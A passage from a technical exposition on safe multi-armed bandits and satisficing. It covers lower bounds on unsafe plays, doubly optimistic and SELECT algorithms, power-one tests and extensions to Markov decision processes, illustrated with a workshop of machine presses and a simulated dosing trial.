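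If the learner has a constant handicap, then in the first workshop it must stop using press C at some point. So for some number $n$, the chance that it runs press C at most $n$ times in all is at least one half. Take any history with $k$ jams in $m\le n$ runs of press C. To get its probability in the second workshop, we multiply its probability in the first by

$$\left(\frac{0.05}{0.2}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.95}{0.8}\right)^{m-k}\ \ge\ \left(\frac14\right)^{n}.$$

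Nothing else in the history changes the ratio, because the learner's choices and the other presses follow the same probabilities in both workshops. Summing over these histories shows that the learner in the second workshop permanently gives up on its best press with probability at least $\frac12\left(\frac14\right)^n$, which may be tiny but isn't zero. For an unsafe arm with damage probability $p$ and a safe one with damage probability $q$, the same argument works with $q/p$ in place of $1/4$. Statisticians call this way of converting probabilities from one world to another a change of measure.

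The argument fails when safe arms never cause damage. If press C never jams in the second workshop, the factor for each jam is $0/0.2$, so any history in which press C jams has probability zero there. The flawless inspector drops a press only after a jam, and therefore never drops a safe one. A worse learner could still lose safe arms by dropping presses that have never jammed, but this is avoidable.

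An inequality that Agrawal and colleagues use for stopping times gives a much better estimate of the risk. Let $N_a$ be the total number of times the learner tries the unsafe arm, and let $\beta$ be the probability that it would abandon the safe arm in the same position. Each try supplies $\mathrm{kl}(p,q)$ of evidence on average, so the whole history supplies $\mathbb{E}[N_a]\,\mathrm{kl}(p,q)$. Reducing the history to one yes-or-no fact, whether the learner abandons the arm, cannot add evidence. That fact is certain in the first world and has probability $\beta$ in the second, so it is worth $\log(1/\beta)$. Hence

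$$\mathbb{E}[N_a]\,\mathrm{kl}(p,q)\ \ge\ \log\frac1\beta,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \beta\ \ge\ e^{-\mathrm{kl}(p,q)\,\mathbb{E}[N_a]}.$$

For example, suppose a learner tries the 20% press 39 times on average. If that press were replaced by one that jams 5% of the time, the learner would abandon the replacement with probability at least 0.4%. If the replacement jammed at exactly the permitted 10%, that probability would be at least 17%. When $q=0$, the divergence is infinite and the lower limit on $\beta$ is zero, as in the flawless case.

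### Why the search for the best arm never ends

A learner that wrongly abandons the best arm loses some reward in every later round. Over $T$ rounds the expected loss is roughly proportional to $\beta T$, so keeping it small requires $\beta$ to shrink about as fast as $1/T$. Putting $\beta=1/T$ into the inequality gives $\mathbb{E}[N_a]\ge\log T/\mathrm{kl}(p,q)$, so the learner has to keep returning to the suspect arm, though less and less often.

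Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a precise version of this in 1985 for bandits without a safety limit. They showed that if an algorithm does well on every problem, the number of times it pulls each inferior arm must grow at least in proportion to $\log T$. Castellano and colleagues compare their own result with this one.

*Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, by Tianrui Chen, Aditya Gangrade and Venkatesh Saligrama, extends the lower bound to bandits with a safety limit. Let $r_a$ be the average reward of arm $a$ and $r^*$ that of the best permitted arm. Rewards are 0 or 1, and independent of damage. For every arm except the best permitted one, their Proposition 6 gives

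$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)]}{\log T}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\mathrm{kl}_{<}(r_a,r^*)+\mathrm{kl}_{>}(\mu_a,\mu)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{kl}_<(x,y)$ is $\mathrm{kl}(x,y)$ if $x<y$ and zero otherwise, and $\mathrm{kl}_>$ is the same with the inequality reversed. The denominator measures how much arm $a$ would have to change to become the best permitted arm. If the arm's reward is too low, it has to rise just above $r^*$, and if the arm is unsafe, its damage probability has to fall to $\mu$.

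The proof again compares two worlds, the original and one in which arm $a$ is altered. A good learner rarely plays arm $a$ in the original world but plays it in almost every round in the altered one. To behave so differently, it needs about $\log T$ of evidence to tell the worlds apart, and only pulls of arm $a$ provide that evidence.

The proposition applies only to algorithms that meet one condition: on every such problem, the average number of plays of each arm other than the best permitted one must grow more slowly than any positive power of $T$, such as $T^{0.1}$ or $T^{0.01}$. The bound does not apply to a learner that always runs press A, because that learner fails the condition wherever another press is better. It also does not apply to the relaxed inspector, because the inspector sometimes drops the best press and then plays a worse one in every remaining round.

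For the repaired press C, which earns more than press B, the reward term is zero and only the jams count. The divergence $\mathrm{kl}(0.2,0.1)$ is 0.0444, so the leading term is $22.5\log T$, which is 156 tries at a thousand rounds, 311 at a million and 467 at a billion. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the relaxed inspector averages at most 39 tries of this press, however long it runs. These figures are not quite comparable, because 39 is a strict upper bound, while $22.5\log T$ describes long-run growth and may be fairly inaccurate at any particular time.

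### What does a wrong discard cost?

Press B jams in 5% of its runs, exactly $\mu-\varepsilon$, so the inspector drops it with probability at most $\alpha=5\%$. A change of measure also gives a lower limit on this probability. The inspector is certain to drop a press that jams at rate $\mu$, and at that moment its score is at most $\log(1/\alpha)+\log\frac{\mu}{\mu-\varepsilon}$. Each record that leads to a discard is therefore at most $\frac{\mu}{\alpha(\mu-\varepsilon)}$ times as probable at rate $\mu$ as at rate $\mu-\varepsilon$. So the chance of losing press B is at least

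$$\alpha\,\frac{\mu-\varepsilon}{\mu}=2.5\%.$$

If the learner discards press B, it falls back on press A and earns 5 an hour instead of 8. This usually happens within the first few hundred runs, so it affects nearly all of the learner's working life. The expected loss is between 0.075 and 0.15 an hour, or 75,000 to 150,000 over a million hours. In exchange, the learner spends about 270 fewer hours on press C than the logarithmic leading term would require. For each unsafe hour avoided, it gives up about what press B earns in 35 to 70 hours. The trade gets worse over time because the loss grows linearly and the saving only logarithmically.

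An operator could shrink the loss by choosing a smaller tolerance. If the workshop will run for $T$ hours and $\alpha=1/T$, the expected loss from dropping press B is at most 3 in total. But then the bound on runs of press C becomes

$$\frac{\log T+\log 2}{0.0954},$$

where 0.0954 is the average rise in the score per run of this press. The bound is 152 at a million hours and rises by about 72 whenever $T$ grows a thousandfold, so the logarithm is back. It is smaller than 311 only because the slack is still in force. The inspector tests press C against a rate of 5%, which is easier to rule out than 10%, and so it still gives up presses in between.

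Castellano and colleagues call the relaxation "mild" in 2020, and the later paper repeats the word. In this workshop the average loss is mild, at 1% to 2% of what press B would have earned. But at least 95 workshops out of 100 keep press B and lose nothing from the tolerance, while the others permanently lose three-eighths of the income.

Having several good presses makes the loss much less likely. The inspector judges each press only on its own record, so with three presses like B, the chance of losing all three is at most $0.05^3$, or one in 8,000. If B is the only safe press, however, wrongly discarding it leaves the owner with nothing to run. An owner who is satisfied with any press that earns at least 5 is not harmed by losing B, as long as A remains. Settling for a fixed standard in this way can even allow constant regret.

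Slack can be the larger concession. Suppose the workshop also has a press that earns 9 and jams in 8% of its runs. It meets the owner's limit and is the best press available, but the inspector is certain to drop it because its jam rate is above 7.24%. The workshop then gives up at least 1 an hour in every case, or about a million over a million hours. Reward and risk often rise together, as with the dose of a drug or the speed of a machine, and then the best permitted action tends to lie just under the limit. Calling the slack "mild" is fair when several comparable arms are well below the threshold. The bandit experiments of Castellano and colleagues can't show how often that happens, because they measure the share of safe arms kept, not the reward.

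### Letting suspects back in

By contrast, the main algorithm in Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama's paper never permanently removes an arm, but the trade-off is a handicap that grows for ever. They call the algorithm "doubly optimistic" because it uses optimistic estimates of both the safety and the reward of each arm.

In each round the learner works out the lowest damage probability and the highest average reward that are still plausible for each arm. It permits every arm whose lowest plausible damage probability is at most $\mu$, and plays the permitted arm with the highest plausible reward. A value counts as plausible if the evidence against it, the number of pulls times the divergence between the observed rate and that value, is at most

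$$\gamma_t=\log\!\left(t\,(\log t)^3\right).$$

For safety, this works much like the inspector's rule, except that the tolerance is now $1/(t(\log t)^3)$ instead of a fixed value. This shrinks slightly faster than $1/t$, and the learner doesn't need to know in advance how long it will run. While an arm is excluded, the evidence against it stays the same and $\gamma_t$ keeps rising, so the learner eventually permits the arm again.

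The learner therefore rarely excludes the best permitted arm. In Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama's analysis, it does so in at most about $e\log\log T+4e$ rounds in expectation, or 18 of the first million. The inspector with $\alpha=0.05$ would be without press B for an average of 25,000 to 50,000 of those rounds.

Unsafe arms come back in the same way. The paper bounds the expected number of unsafe plays by a sum over the unsafe arms, with leading term

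$$\sum_{a:\,\mu_a>\mu}\frac{(1+\eta)\log T}{\max\{\mathrm{kl}_<(r_a,r^*),\,\mathrm{kl}_>(\mu_a,\mu)\}}$$

for any $\eta>0$. For the repaired press C the coefficient is again 22.5, so in the long run no algorithm that meets the condition of Proposition 6 can do much better. For an arm that is both unsafe and poorly paid, the lower bound has the sum of the two divergences where this one has the larger, so up to a factor of two remains open. The smaller terms matter in practice. At the millionth round, a learner that has seen press C jam in 20% of its runs would still permit it until it had run it 488 times, because $\gamma_t$ is well above $\log t$ at that point.

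The simulations used the simpler $\log t$ and compared the doubly optimistic learner with two earlier methods. One test had four arms with average rewards of 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6 and damage probabilities of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, under a limit of 0.5. Over 50,000 rounds, the doubly optimistic learner played the unsafe arm about 550 times, while the earlier methods played it at least 8,000 times. The learner's count was close to the theory's leading term for this arm, which is 537.

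The rivals did badly partly because they were designed for a different goal, which is to find the best mixture of arms whose average damage stays within the limit. Safe rounds can then offset harmful ones. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama give an example with two arms, one that earns 0.5 and never does damage and one that earns 1 and always does. Under a limit of 10%, the best mixture plays the harmful arm in one round out of ten forever, so its handicap grows linearly. This may suit a company with a budget for breakages, but in a drug trial, safe doses for other patients don't help the patient who gets the harmful one.

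The same four arms are a hard case for the relaxed inspector. With $\varepsilon=\alpha=0.05$, it would try the unsafe arm at most 124 times on average, less than a quarter of 550. But the best permitted arm lies exactly at the limit, so the inspector is certain to drop it, after at most 617 tries on average. The learner would then have to play the arm that earns 0.4. Over 50,000 rounds, it would lose nearly 10,000 of a possible 30,000 in reward to avoid about 430 unsafe plays.

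A more realistic test used response and infection rates from a phase 2 trial of a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, with simulated patients:

| Dose | Patients who responded | Patients with infections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mg | 36.0% | 16.0% |
| 25 mg | 34.0% | 25.9% |
| 75 mg | 46.9% | 18.4% |
| 150 mg | 46.5% | 20.9% |
| 300 mg | 53.7% | 29.3% |

With an infection limit of 21%, the best permitted dose is 75 mg, and 25 mg and 300 mg are unsafe. The leading term of the bound on the number of unsafe doses given is $81\log T$, or about 880 after 50,000 patients, and the simulated counts stayed within it. Versions of the algorithm that replace one or both confidence bounds with Bayesian estimates gave fewer unsafe doses. But 50,000 patients is far more than any phase 2 trial enrols, so the test is more useful for checking the theory than for planning a trial.

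An inspector could have kept the number of unsafe doses in this trial below a constant. To have at least a 95% chance of keeping the 75 mg dose, it would need $\alpha=0.05$ and a slack of at most 2.6 percentage points. With a slack of exactly 2.6 points, it would give the two unsafe doses at most about 500 times on average, however long the trial ran. But choosing that slack requires already knowing that 75 mg causes infections in 18.4% of patients, which the trial is meant to find out.

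If the limit drops to 19%, the 150 mg dose becomes unsafe by just under two percentage points. The leading term for the number of times it is given is about $870\log T$, or some 9,500 doses after 50,000 patients. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama take cases like this as a reason to prefer their regret, which penalizes a slight breach only lightly, over a count of unsafe plays, because gaps too small to detect can inflate the count. This is a reasonable objection to the handicap as a measure of harm, but a weaker one when the operator has to answer for every choice above the limit, as under a legal limit on a dose.

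When actions vary continuously, it helps to tolerate actions just above the limit, whereas the inspector's slack sacrifices arms just below it. In *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022) considered mixtures of drugs whose benefits and side effects are linear in the doses. For every method there is a problem on which either the lost reward or the total constraint violation grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, even though the problem would be easy if the learner knew the constraints. This happens because the learner can't locate the best permitted mixture more precisely than about $1/\sqrt{T}$. If the operator ignores violations smaller than some fixed amount, both totals grow only as $(\log T)^2$, which is still unbounded.

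### Can a learner do without slack?

Castellano and colleagues write that slack allows their test to end in finite time. This is true of their test, because with $\varepsilon=0$ the two hypothetical rates are equal, every outcome changes the score by zero, and the inspector never drops anything. But statisticians have known since the 1960s how to test $\mu_a\le\mu$ against $\mu_a>\mu$ with no gap between them. They call a test "power one" if it is certain to flag every arm that breaks the limit. Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins studied such tests in 1967, and Robbins developed them with several collaborators over the following decade.

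Their method relies on the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a running total can drift from its average by chance. After $n$ runs, a press that jams at exactly 10% has produced about $0.1n$ jams. Its surplus over that figure repeatedly reaches about $\sqrt{0.18\,n\log\log n}$ but in the long run never goes more than slightly beyond. After a million runs this is about 690 jams. By then, a press that jams in 10.1% of its runs has an average surplus of 1,000. So the tester draws a boundary that rises slightly faster than a safe press's surplus can but more slowly than $n$, and that starts high enough that a safe press ever crosses it with probability at most $\alpha$. The surplus of any unsafe press grows in proportion to $n$ and eventually crosses. Robbins and his collaborators also bounded the average time this takes, as *Optimal Anytime-Valid Tests for Composite Nulls*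 (2025) recounts.

A learner with such a test keeps every safe arm with probability at least $1-\alpha$, including one exactly at the limit. It needs no slack, but its handicap depends on how close the unsafe arms are to the limit. Agrawal and colleagues' lower bound implies that it tries an unsafe arm at least $\log(1/\alpha)/\mathrm{kl}(\mu_a,\mu)$ times on average. The table compares this minimum with the relaxed inspector's maximum, for $\mu=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.05$.

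| Damage probability | Any test without slack: at least | Inspector with $\varepsilon=0.05$: at most |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67 | 39 |
| 15% | 245 | 64 |
| 11% | 5,550 | 131 |
| 10.1% | 541,000 | 172 |

The left-hand column has no ceiling as the damage probability approaches 10%, and close to the limit even those figures are too low. R. H. Farrell proved in 1964, for common one-parameter families of distributions, that the average number of tries must at times reach the order of

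$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_a,\mu)}\,\log\log\frac{1}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_a,\mu)}.$$

The extra factor arises because the tester doesn't know how small the excess is, so it has to look for a large excess first and progressively smaller ones later. Each search could raise a false alarm on an arm at the limit. To keep the total probability of a false alarm within $\alpha$, the tester has to demand more evidence for the later searches. The factor is small because the double logarithm grows so slowly. For the 10.1% press it is about 2.5, compared with 3 for $\log(1/\alpha)$.

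In 2025, Agrawal and colleagues extended Farrell's result to much broader kinds of data and showed that almost every member of a typical sequence of ever-closer alternatives is this hard. They also constructed tests that match the lower limits up to constant factors for data between 0 and 1, such as records of damage. A similar double logarithm appears in *An iterated-logarithm price of anytime validity for log-optimal e-processes* (Corenflos, 2026) as the loss from keeping evidence valid whenever the tester stops.

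With a well-chosen test of power one, a learner facing a fixed, finite set of arms has a constant handicap without any slack. The choice of test matters, since Agrawal and colleagues describe one that is certain to flag every bad case but takes infinitely long on average, because it waits for a period calculated from the first observation before it starts to count. Even with a good test, the constant depends on the unknown $\mu_a$, as it does for the flawless inspector, so the operator cannot state it beforehand.

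To state a bound beforehand, the operator has to give up arms near the limit, whatever the test. Suppose a learner averages at most $c$ tries of every unsafe arm, however close that arm is to the threshold. Take the earlier inequality for $\beta$ and let the unsafe damage probability $p$ fall towards $\mu$. A safe arm with damage probability $q$ then has to go with probability at least

$$\beta\ \ge\ e^{-c\,\mathrm{kl}(\mu,q)}.$$

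For an arm exactly at the limit, $q=\mu$, the right-hand side is 1, so the learner is certain to abandon it. With $\varepsilon=\alpha=0.05$, the inspector's ceiling is $c=179$. Any learner with that ceiling must abandon a 9% press with probability at least 90%, an 8% press with probability at least 63% and a 5% press with probability at least 2.5%. The inspector always abandons 8% and 9% presses, so a better test with the same ceiling could save some of them, but no such test could save most of them.

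Which kind of constant to choose depends on how bad it is to exceed the limit slightly. A learner without slack may run the 10.1% press more than half a million times before dropping it, and each run adds one to the handicap. In 541,000 runs, that press produces about 540 more jams than one exactly at the limit. If the owner can accept those extra jams over 60 years of hourly runs, a test of power one keeps more good presses, but an owner who needs a ceiling on unsafe runs before the first press starts must allow some slack.

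## Does settling for a good-enough action also keep failures bounded?

The relaxed inspector has to condemn each unsafe press separately, although the workshop runs only one press an hour. A learner could instead find one press that meets the owner's limit, keep using it and leave the others unclassified. The economist Herbert Simon called this "satisficing" in 1956. A satisficing learner can also have a constant handicap, but most of the theory uses a different score, in which running a press slightly over the limit counts very little.

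### Weighing each shortfall

Satisficing theory usually has one signal, a reward, and a standard $S$ that an arm's average reward should reach. To apply it to damage, let a harmless run earn 1 and a jam earn 0. Arm $a$ then has average reward $1-\mu_a$, the standard is $S=1-\mu$ (90% in the workshop), and an arm misses the standard exactly when it is unsafe. The satisficing regret after $T$ rounds is

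$$R_S(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\{\mu_{A_t}-\mu,\,0\}.$$

This is the constraint violation from the first section without the offsetting, so the eight-hour sequence there has a satisficing regret of 0.60 and a handicap of 3. The two scores diverge as an unsafe arm gets closer to the limit:

| Damage probability | Shortfall per run | Unsafe runs that add up to a regret of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.20 | 5 |
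| 11% | 0.01 | 100 |
| 10.1% | 0.001 | 1,000 |

The satisficing gap $\Delta_S$ is the distance from the limit to the nearest unsafe arm. Every unsafe pull adds at least $\Delta_S$ to the regret, so

$$H_T\le \frac{R_S(T)}{\Delta_S}.$$

With finitely many arms, every unsafe arm misses the safety limit by at least some fixed gap, so a constant bound on satisficing regret also gives a constant bound on the handicap, though possibly a much larger one. With a continuous setting, unsafe choices can be arbitrarily close to the limit, so the handicap may be unbounded. Suppose the limit on a press's jam rate is 10%, and a learner adjusts the press's speed so that the jam rate in hour $t$ is 10% plus $10\%/t^2$. The learner's total satisficing regret stays below 0.17, but every hour is unsafe.

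### Why a known standard helps

*Satisficing in Gaussian bandit problems* (Reverdy and Leonard, 2014) set the goal of earning a reward above a threshold as often as possible. In the workshop, that means finding the press that jams least, which is ordinary optimisation again. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015) defined the shortfall in terms of average reward. It also separated "satisfaction", having an arm above the threshold, from "sufficiency", being confident enough that the arm is above it. The 2017 journal version claimed that satisficing regret must still grow logarithmically.

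That claim is wrong, as Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023) show in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*. The claim's proof used a lower bound for a learner that has to find all the arms above the threshold, but a satisficing learner needs to find only one.

Their own algorithm builds on a 2013 result by Sébastien Bubeck, Vianney Perchet and Philippe Rigollet, who showed that ordinary regret can stay constant if the learner knows the best arm's average reward and a lower limit on its lead over the second-best. Those two numbers give a reference value that only the best arm exceeds. Aurélien Garivier, Pierre Ménard and Gilles Stoltz showed in 2019 that knowing the best arm's average reward is enough. Learners rarely know either number, but when an operator sets a safety limit, that limit serves as a reference value.

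The simplest algorithm of Michel and colleagues tries each arm once. After that, if the arm with the best average so far meets the standard, the learner plays it, and otherwise it picks an arm at random. Their proof bounds the pulls of each unsafe arm, which makes it a bound on the handicap too. After its first pull, the learner plays an unsafe arm $a$ in only two situations:

- The arm's record looks good enough. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the probability of this after $n$ pulls is at most $e^{-2n(\mu_a-\mu)^2}$, and these probabilities add up to at most $1/(2(\mu_a-\mu)^2)$.
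- No arm's record looks good enough, and the random choice falls on $a$. It is equally likely to fall on the safest arm, so the expected number of such pulls is the same for both. For the safest arm, each of these pulls requires a misleadingly bad record. If that arm is safer than the limit by $\Delta_*$, such records account for at most $1/(2\Delta_*^2)$ pulls.

Hence

$$\mathbb{E}[N_a]\le 1+\frac{1}{2(\mu_a-\mu)^2}+\frac{1}{2\Delta_*^2}.$$

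The published constants are four times larger because they cover a wider class of rewards. The margin $\Delta_*$ is called the "exceeding gap", and it is 0.08 in the workshop because of press A. For press C the formula gives a bound of 92 runs, but it is very loose when jam rates are low. Summing the exact binomial probabilities in the same argument gives at most 5.4 runs on average, while the relaxed inspector needs at least 13.5. The satisficing learner is quicker because it abandons press C after one early jam, provided another press still looks acceptable.

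This learner needs neither slack nor a tolerance, but it tracks only jams, so it may settle on press A when press B would earn more. Its bound also depends on unknown gaps. For a press that jams in 10.1% of its runs, the bound's second term alone is 500,000 runs.

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, found a rule simple enough to follow by hand. In the workshop, each press gains 0.1 credits per run and loses 1 per jam, and the learner always runs the press with the highest balance. This favours presses with long good records when some balances are positive, and presses with few runs when all are negative. If any presses are safe, the learner eventually runs only those, with probability one. They also argue that ordinary regret stays finite when the standard lies midway between the best and second-best arms, though they acknowledge in a footnote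 that the proof uses approximations.

### SELECT

Methods that check every arm build up a large total shortfall when there are many arms, and arms just below the standard are hard to rule out. If an arm misses the standard by $\delta$, a learner that drops it only once its average looks bad needs about $1/\delta^2$ pulls. Each pull falls short by $\delta$ on average, so the total shortfall is about $1/\delta$. With a continuous range of actions, $\delta$ can be arbitrarily small, so this total can be arbitrarily large.

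Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, avoid this with an algorithm called SELECT, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025 and since extended. It uses an "oracle", which can be any ordinary bandit algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than linearly. With a standard oracle for finitely many arms, cycle $i$ goes as follows:

1. Run the oracle for $4^i$ rounds, then pick one of those rounds at random and take the arm played in it as the candidate.
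2. Play the candidate $4^i$ times, whatever happens.
3. Keep playing it as long as its lower confidence bound, its average reward minus $\sqrt{4\log n/n}$ after $n$ of these plays, is at least $S$.
4. If the bound falls below $S$, start cycle $i+1$.

Picking a random round works because a good oracle plays good arms most of the time. In the third step, the learner keeps an arm only while it has enough evidence that the arm meets the standard, whereas the usual test keeps an arm until there is enough evidence that it doesn't. An arm below the standard can therefore survive only if its observed average exceeds its true mean by more than the whole confidence margin. On average the learner drops such an arm within about one further pull, however small its shortfall, so the satisficing gap doesn't appear in SELECT's bound.

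The strict test also rejects good arms until the second step is long enough, which takes longer when the exceeding gap is smaller. In the workshop, the confidence margin is 0.165 after 1,024 runs, 0.090 after 4,096 and 0.049 after 16,384. Press A beats the standard by 0.08, so it has no realistic chance of passing before the seventh cycle. The first six cycles take 10,920 hours, well over a year. SELECT is meant for large or continuous sets of choices, but for three presses the simpler method is much better.

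Feng and colleagues prove that the total is nevertheless finite. The bound on the expected shortfall within a cycle roughly doubles each time, because the oracle's regret grows with the square root of a length that quadruples. Once the cycles are long enough for the exceeding gap, each one has at most a 1 in 4 chance of ending in a restart. Later cycles therefore contribute about half as much as the one before. For $K$ arms the expected satisficing regret is at most

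$$\frac{K}{\Delta_*}\times\text{(powers of }\log(K/\Delta_*)).$$

No learner can do much better in general. For any learner and any exceeding gap $\Delta_*$ below 1/20, there is a problem with $K$ arms on which the learner's satisficing regret is at least on the order of $K/\Delta_*$. The rate makes sense because it takes about $1/\Delta_*^2$ pulls to tell an arm slightly above the standard from one slightly below it, and each pull of the lower arm adds about $\Delta_*$ to the regret.

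When the satisficing gap is the larger of the two, Garivier's older method can have the smaller regret bound, which is of order $K/\Delta_S$. A variant of SELECT stops the forced plays early if the candidate's upper confidence bound drops below the standard, and the variant's regret is within logarithmic factors of the smaller of the two bounds.

### Experiments

Michel and colleagues tested 20 arms with average rewards from 0 to 0.95 and a standard of 0.8, which four arms met. Over 100 runs, the average satisficing regret of their algorithm, SAT-UCB, levelled off, while the regret of ordinary bandit algorithms and of Reverdy and colleagues' algorithm kept growing. SAT-UCB works like the simple method above, but when no arm's observed average meets the standard, it picks at random only among arms that could still plausibly meet it. A version without the random choice did even better, but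 nobody has proved a constant bound for it, and a reviewer found an error in an earlier attempt.

Feng and colleagues ran four arms with averages of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 against a standard of 0.7, using the variant with the early stop and data carried over between cycles. Averaged over 5,000 runs:

| Algorithm | Satisficing regret |
|---|---|
| SELECT variant, SAT-UCB | Almost flat after 2,500 rounds |
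| Garivier's method | Almost flat after 6,000 rounds, at the highest level of all |
| Thompson sampling, satisficing Thompson sampling | Still rising at 7,000 rounds |

Thompson sampling plays each arm with the probability that it is the best, given the data so far. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2022) introduced the satisficing version for learners that value early rewards more than late ones. SELECT had the lowest regret in the test when it used Thompson sampling as its oracle. The nearest unsatisfactory arm was 0.1 below the standard, so the handicap was at most ten times the regret.

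That conversion isn't available for the pricing test, where the learner could choose any avocado price from \$0 to \$4. The test used a demand curve fitted to 52 weeks of New York sales from 2015 and a revenue standard of 8.0 in rescaled units. SELECT's regret levelled off after about 3,000 rounds, and no other method's did. The standard was fairly easy to meet, since any price from about \$1.61 to \$2.65 meets it under the fitted curve. SELECT's flat regret curve shows that its total shortfall was no longer growing noticeably, but a learner stuck at \$1.60 would also produce a nearly flat curve while missing the standard slightly in every round.

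### Rare, very long failures

A constant bound on the expected handicap, like any bound in expectation, still allows terrible individual runs. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of running press C for a million hours adds only 1 to the expected handicap.

Feng and colleagues cite a result by Lin Fan and Peter Glynn that well-optimised ordinary bandit algorithms, including Thompson sampling, have regret proportional to $T$ with probability at least of order $1/T$. A distribution of regret is "light-tailed" if the probability of regret above $x$ falls at least as fast as $e^{-x^\zeta}$, up to constants, for some $\zeta>0$, and "heavy-tailed" otherwise. If ordinary regret is light-tailed, its average must grow as a power of $T$.

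SELECT's satisficing regret can also be heavy-tailed. For some two-armed problems, it exceeds $T/14$ with probability at least $\frac14e^{-2(\log T)^2}$. This bound is enough to establish a heavy tail, but it isn't alarming by itself, because at $T=1{,}000$ the guaranteed probability is about one in $10^{42}$, though the true probability may be higher.

SELECT-LITE, a modified version of SELECT, lets cycles grow as a power of the cycle number instead of exponentially, so a few unlucky restarts can't lead to an enormous cycle. It also uses wider confidence margins, so a bad candidate is very unlikely to be kept for long. As a result, the satisficing regret has both a light tail and a constant average, but the constant is worse. With finitely many arms, SELECT's bound grows roughly as $1/\Delta_*$, while SELECT-LITE's grows as $1/\Delta_*^{1.4}$ for $\zeta=0.1$ and $1/\Delta_*^{3.9}$ for $\zeta=0.4$.

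In 10,000 simulated runs of 10,000 rounds each, very large regrets were rarer with SELECT-LITE than with SELECT. The tail was thinner with $\zeta=0.1$ than with $\zeta=0.4$, although the larger value is better in theory. With $\zeta=0.1$ the first three oracle phases last 1, 512 and 19,683 rounds, so the learner usually settled within a cycle or two and had few chances to be unlucky repeatedly.

The proof for SELECT-LITE is more useful for counting failures than its headline result, because it bounds the total time spent on oracle phases, forced plays and tests of bad candidates, and unsafe pulls can happen only in that time. So the handicap also has a constant average and a light tail, even if unsafe arms lie arbitrarily close to the limit. The same holds for a continuous dial, which the relaxed inspector can't handle. For finitely many arms and $\zeta=0.1$, the bound on the handicap grows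 roughly as $1/\Delta_*^{2.5}$.

The same step fails for SELECT, at least with the published estimate. Each late cycle is four times as long as the one before and at most a quarter as likely to happen, so the expected length needn't shrink from one cycle to the next. This is probably a weakness of the estimate, since later cycles also choose better candidates.

### When nothing is good enough

All these constants assume that some arm beats the standard. If none does, every pull is unsafe, and the handicap rises by one each round. SAT-UCB and SELECT then fall back on ordinary optimisation and end up mostly playing the least bad arm, because their ordinary regret grows logarithmically and roughly as $\sqrt{KT}$, respectively. Garivier's method does worse, with linear regret in the four-arm test when no arm beat the standard.

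This is the most important difference from the relaxed inspector, who would eventually scrap every press and leave the workshop idle. The least bad price is a sensible fallback for an online shop with an ambitious revenue target, but an operator with a hard safety limit would need to add a stopping rule. Adding "run nothing" as an arm doesn't solve the problem, because that arm never causes damage, so the learner could settle on it immediately.

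If the best arm exactly meets the standard, the exceeding gap is zero and SELECT's constant bound becomes infinite, though its square-root bound still holds. An adaptation of Garivier's method keeps satisficing regret constant even in this case.

The constant bound can also disappear if the arms change over time, according to a 2026 result by Zhang and colleagues cited in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2026). Feng, Ma and Zhu extend SELECT to learners with limited resources, such as a purchasing budget. These learners may need to mix several arms, so their regret depends on the mixture's average reward. For safety, this brings back the offsetting problem, because a mixture that includes an unsafe arm can have zero satisficing regret.

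### From single choices to sequences

In an MDP, a learner could treat each policy as an arm, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Markov Decision Processes* (Hajiabolhassan and Ortner, 2025) avoids this by having the learner build a model of the rewards and transitions. A policy is good enough if its long-run average reward meets the standard. In each episode, the learner computes the best policy for its current model. If that policy meets the standard in the model, the learner follows it until it has visited every state the policy keeps returning to. Otherwise, the learner collects more observations of every action in every state.

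If the best policy beats the standard, the expected regret against the standard stays below a constant. For $N$ states and $K$ actions, the bound includes the term

$$\frac{K N^2 D^{7/2}}{\Delta_*^2}$$

times logarithms, where $D$ is the "diameter", the longest average time needed to get from one state to another by the quickest route. Even a workshop with a cool and a hot room, three presses, a diameter of 10 hours and an exceeding gap of 0.05 gives about 15 million. The known lower bound is of order $KN$ divided by the satisficing gap, or 120 if that gap is also 0.05. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner didn't try to optimise the constant and expect that parts of it come from the method of proof.

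A second algorithm also handles standards that no policy can reach, and in that case it has the usual guarantees on ordinary regret. Neither algorithm has a proven constant bound when the best policy exactly meets the standard.

The proof also limits the expected time spent following policies that miss the standard, which is the closest thing here to a handicap. But a policy that meets the standard can still include unsafe actions. It could forever run press C when the room is cool and press A when it is hot, as long as the overall jam rate stayed within 10%. The theorem also requires that the learner can get from any state to any other, so that it can recover from every mistake. A jam that starts a fire and destroys the workshop would violate that assumption.

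## What changes when harm appears several steps after the action?

In a bandit, a jam can be traced to the press that caused it, but in an MDP the action that made damage unavoidable may have come several steps earlier and looked harmless. Castellano and colleagues therefore judge each state-action pair (an action taken in a particular state) by what could follow it. A pair is unsafe if some chance of damage remains whatever the learner does afterwards. The handicap is again the number of unsafe actions so far.

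This amounts to a threshold of zero applied to the whole future instead of a single round. An action isn't unsafe just because the learner might make a mistake later. A robot driving towards a wall is acting safely as long as it can be certain of stopping. After that point everything it does is unsafe, even braking, so one bad decision can add several unsafe actions to the handicap.

### The barrier function

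In December 2020, two months after the handicap paper, Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, introduced a table that records which pairs are safe. In the later notation, its ideal version is

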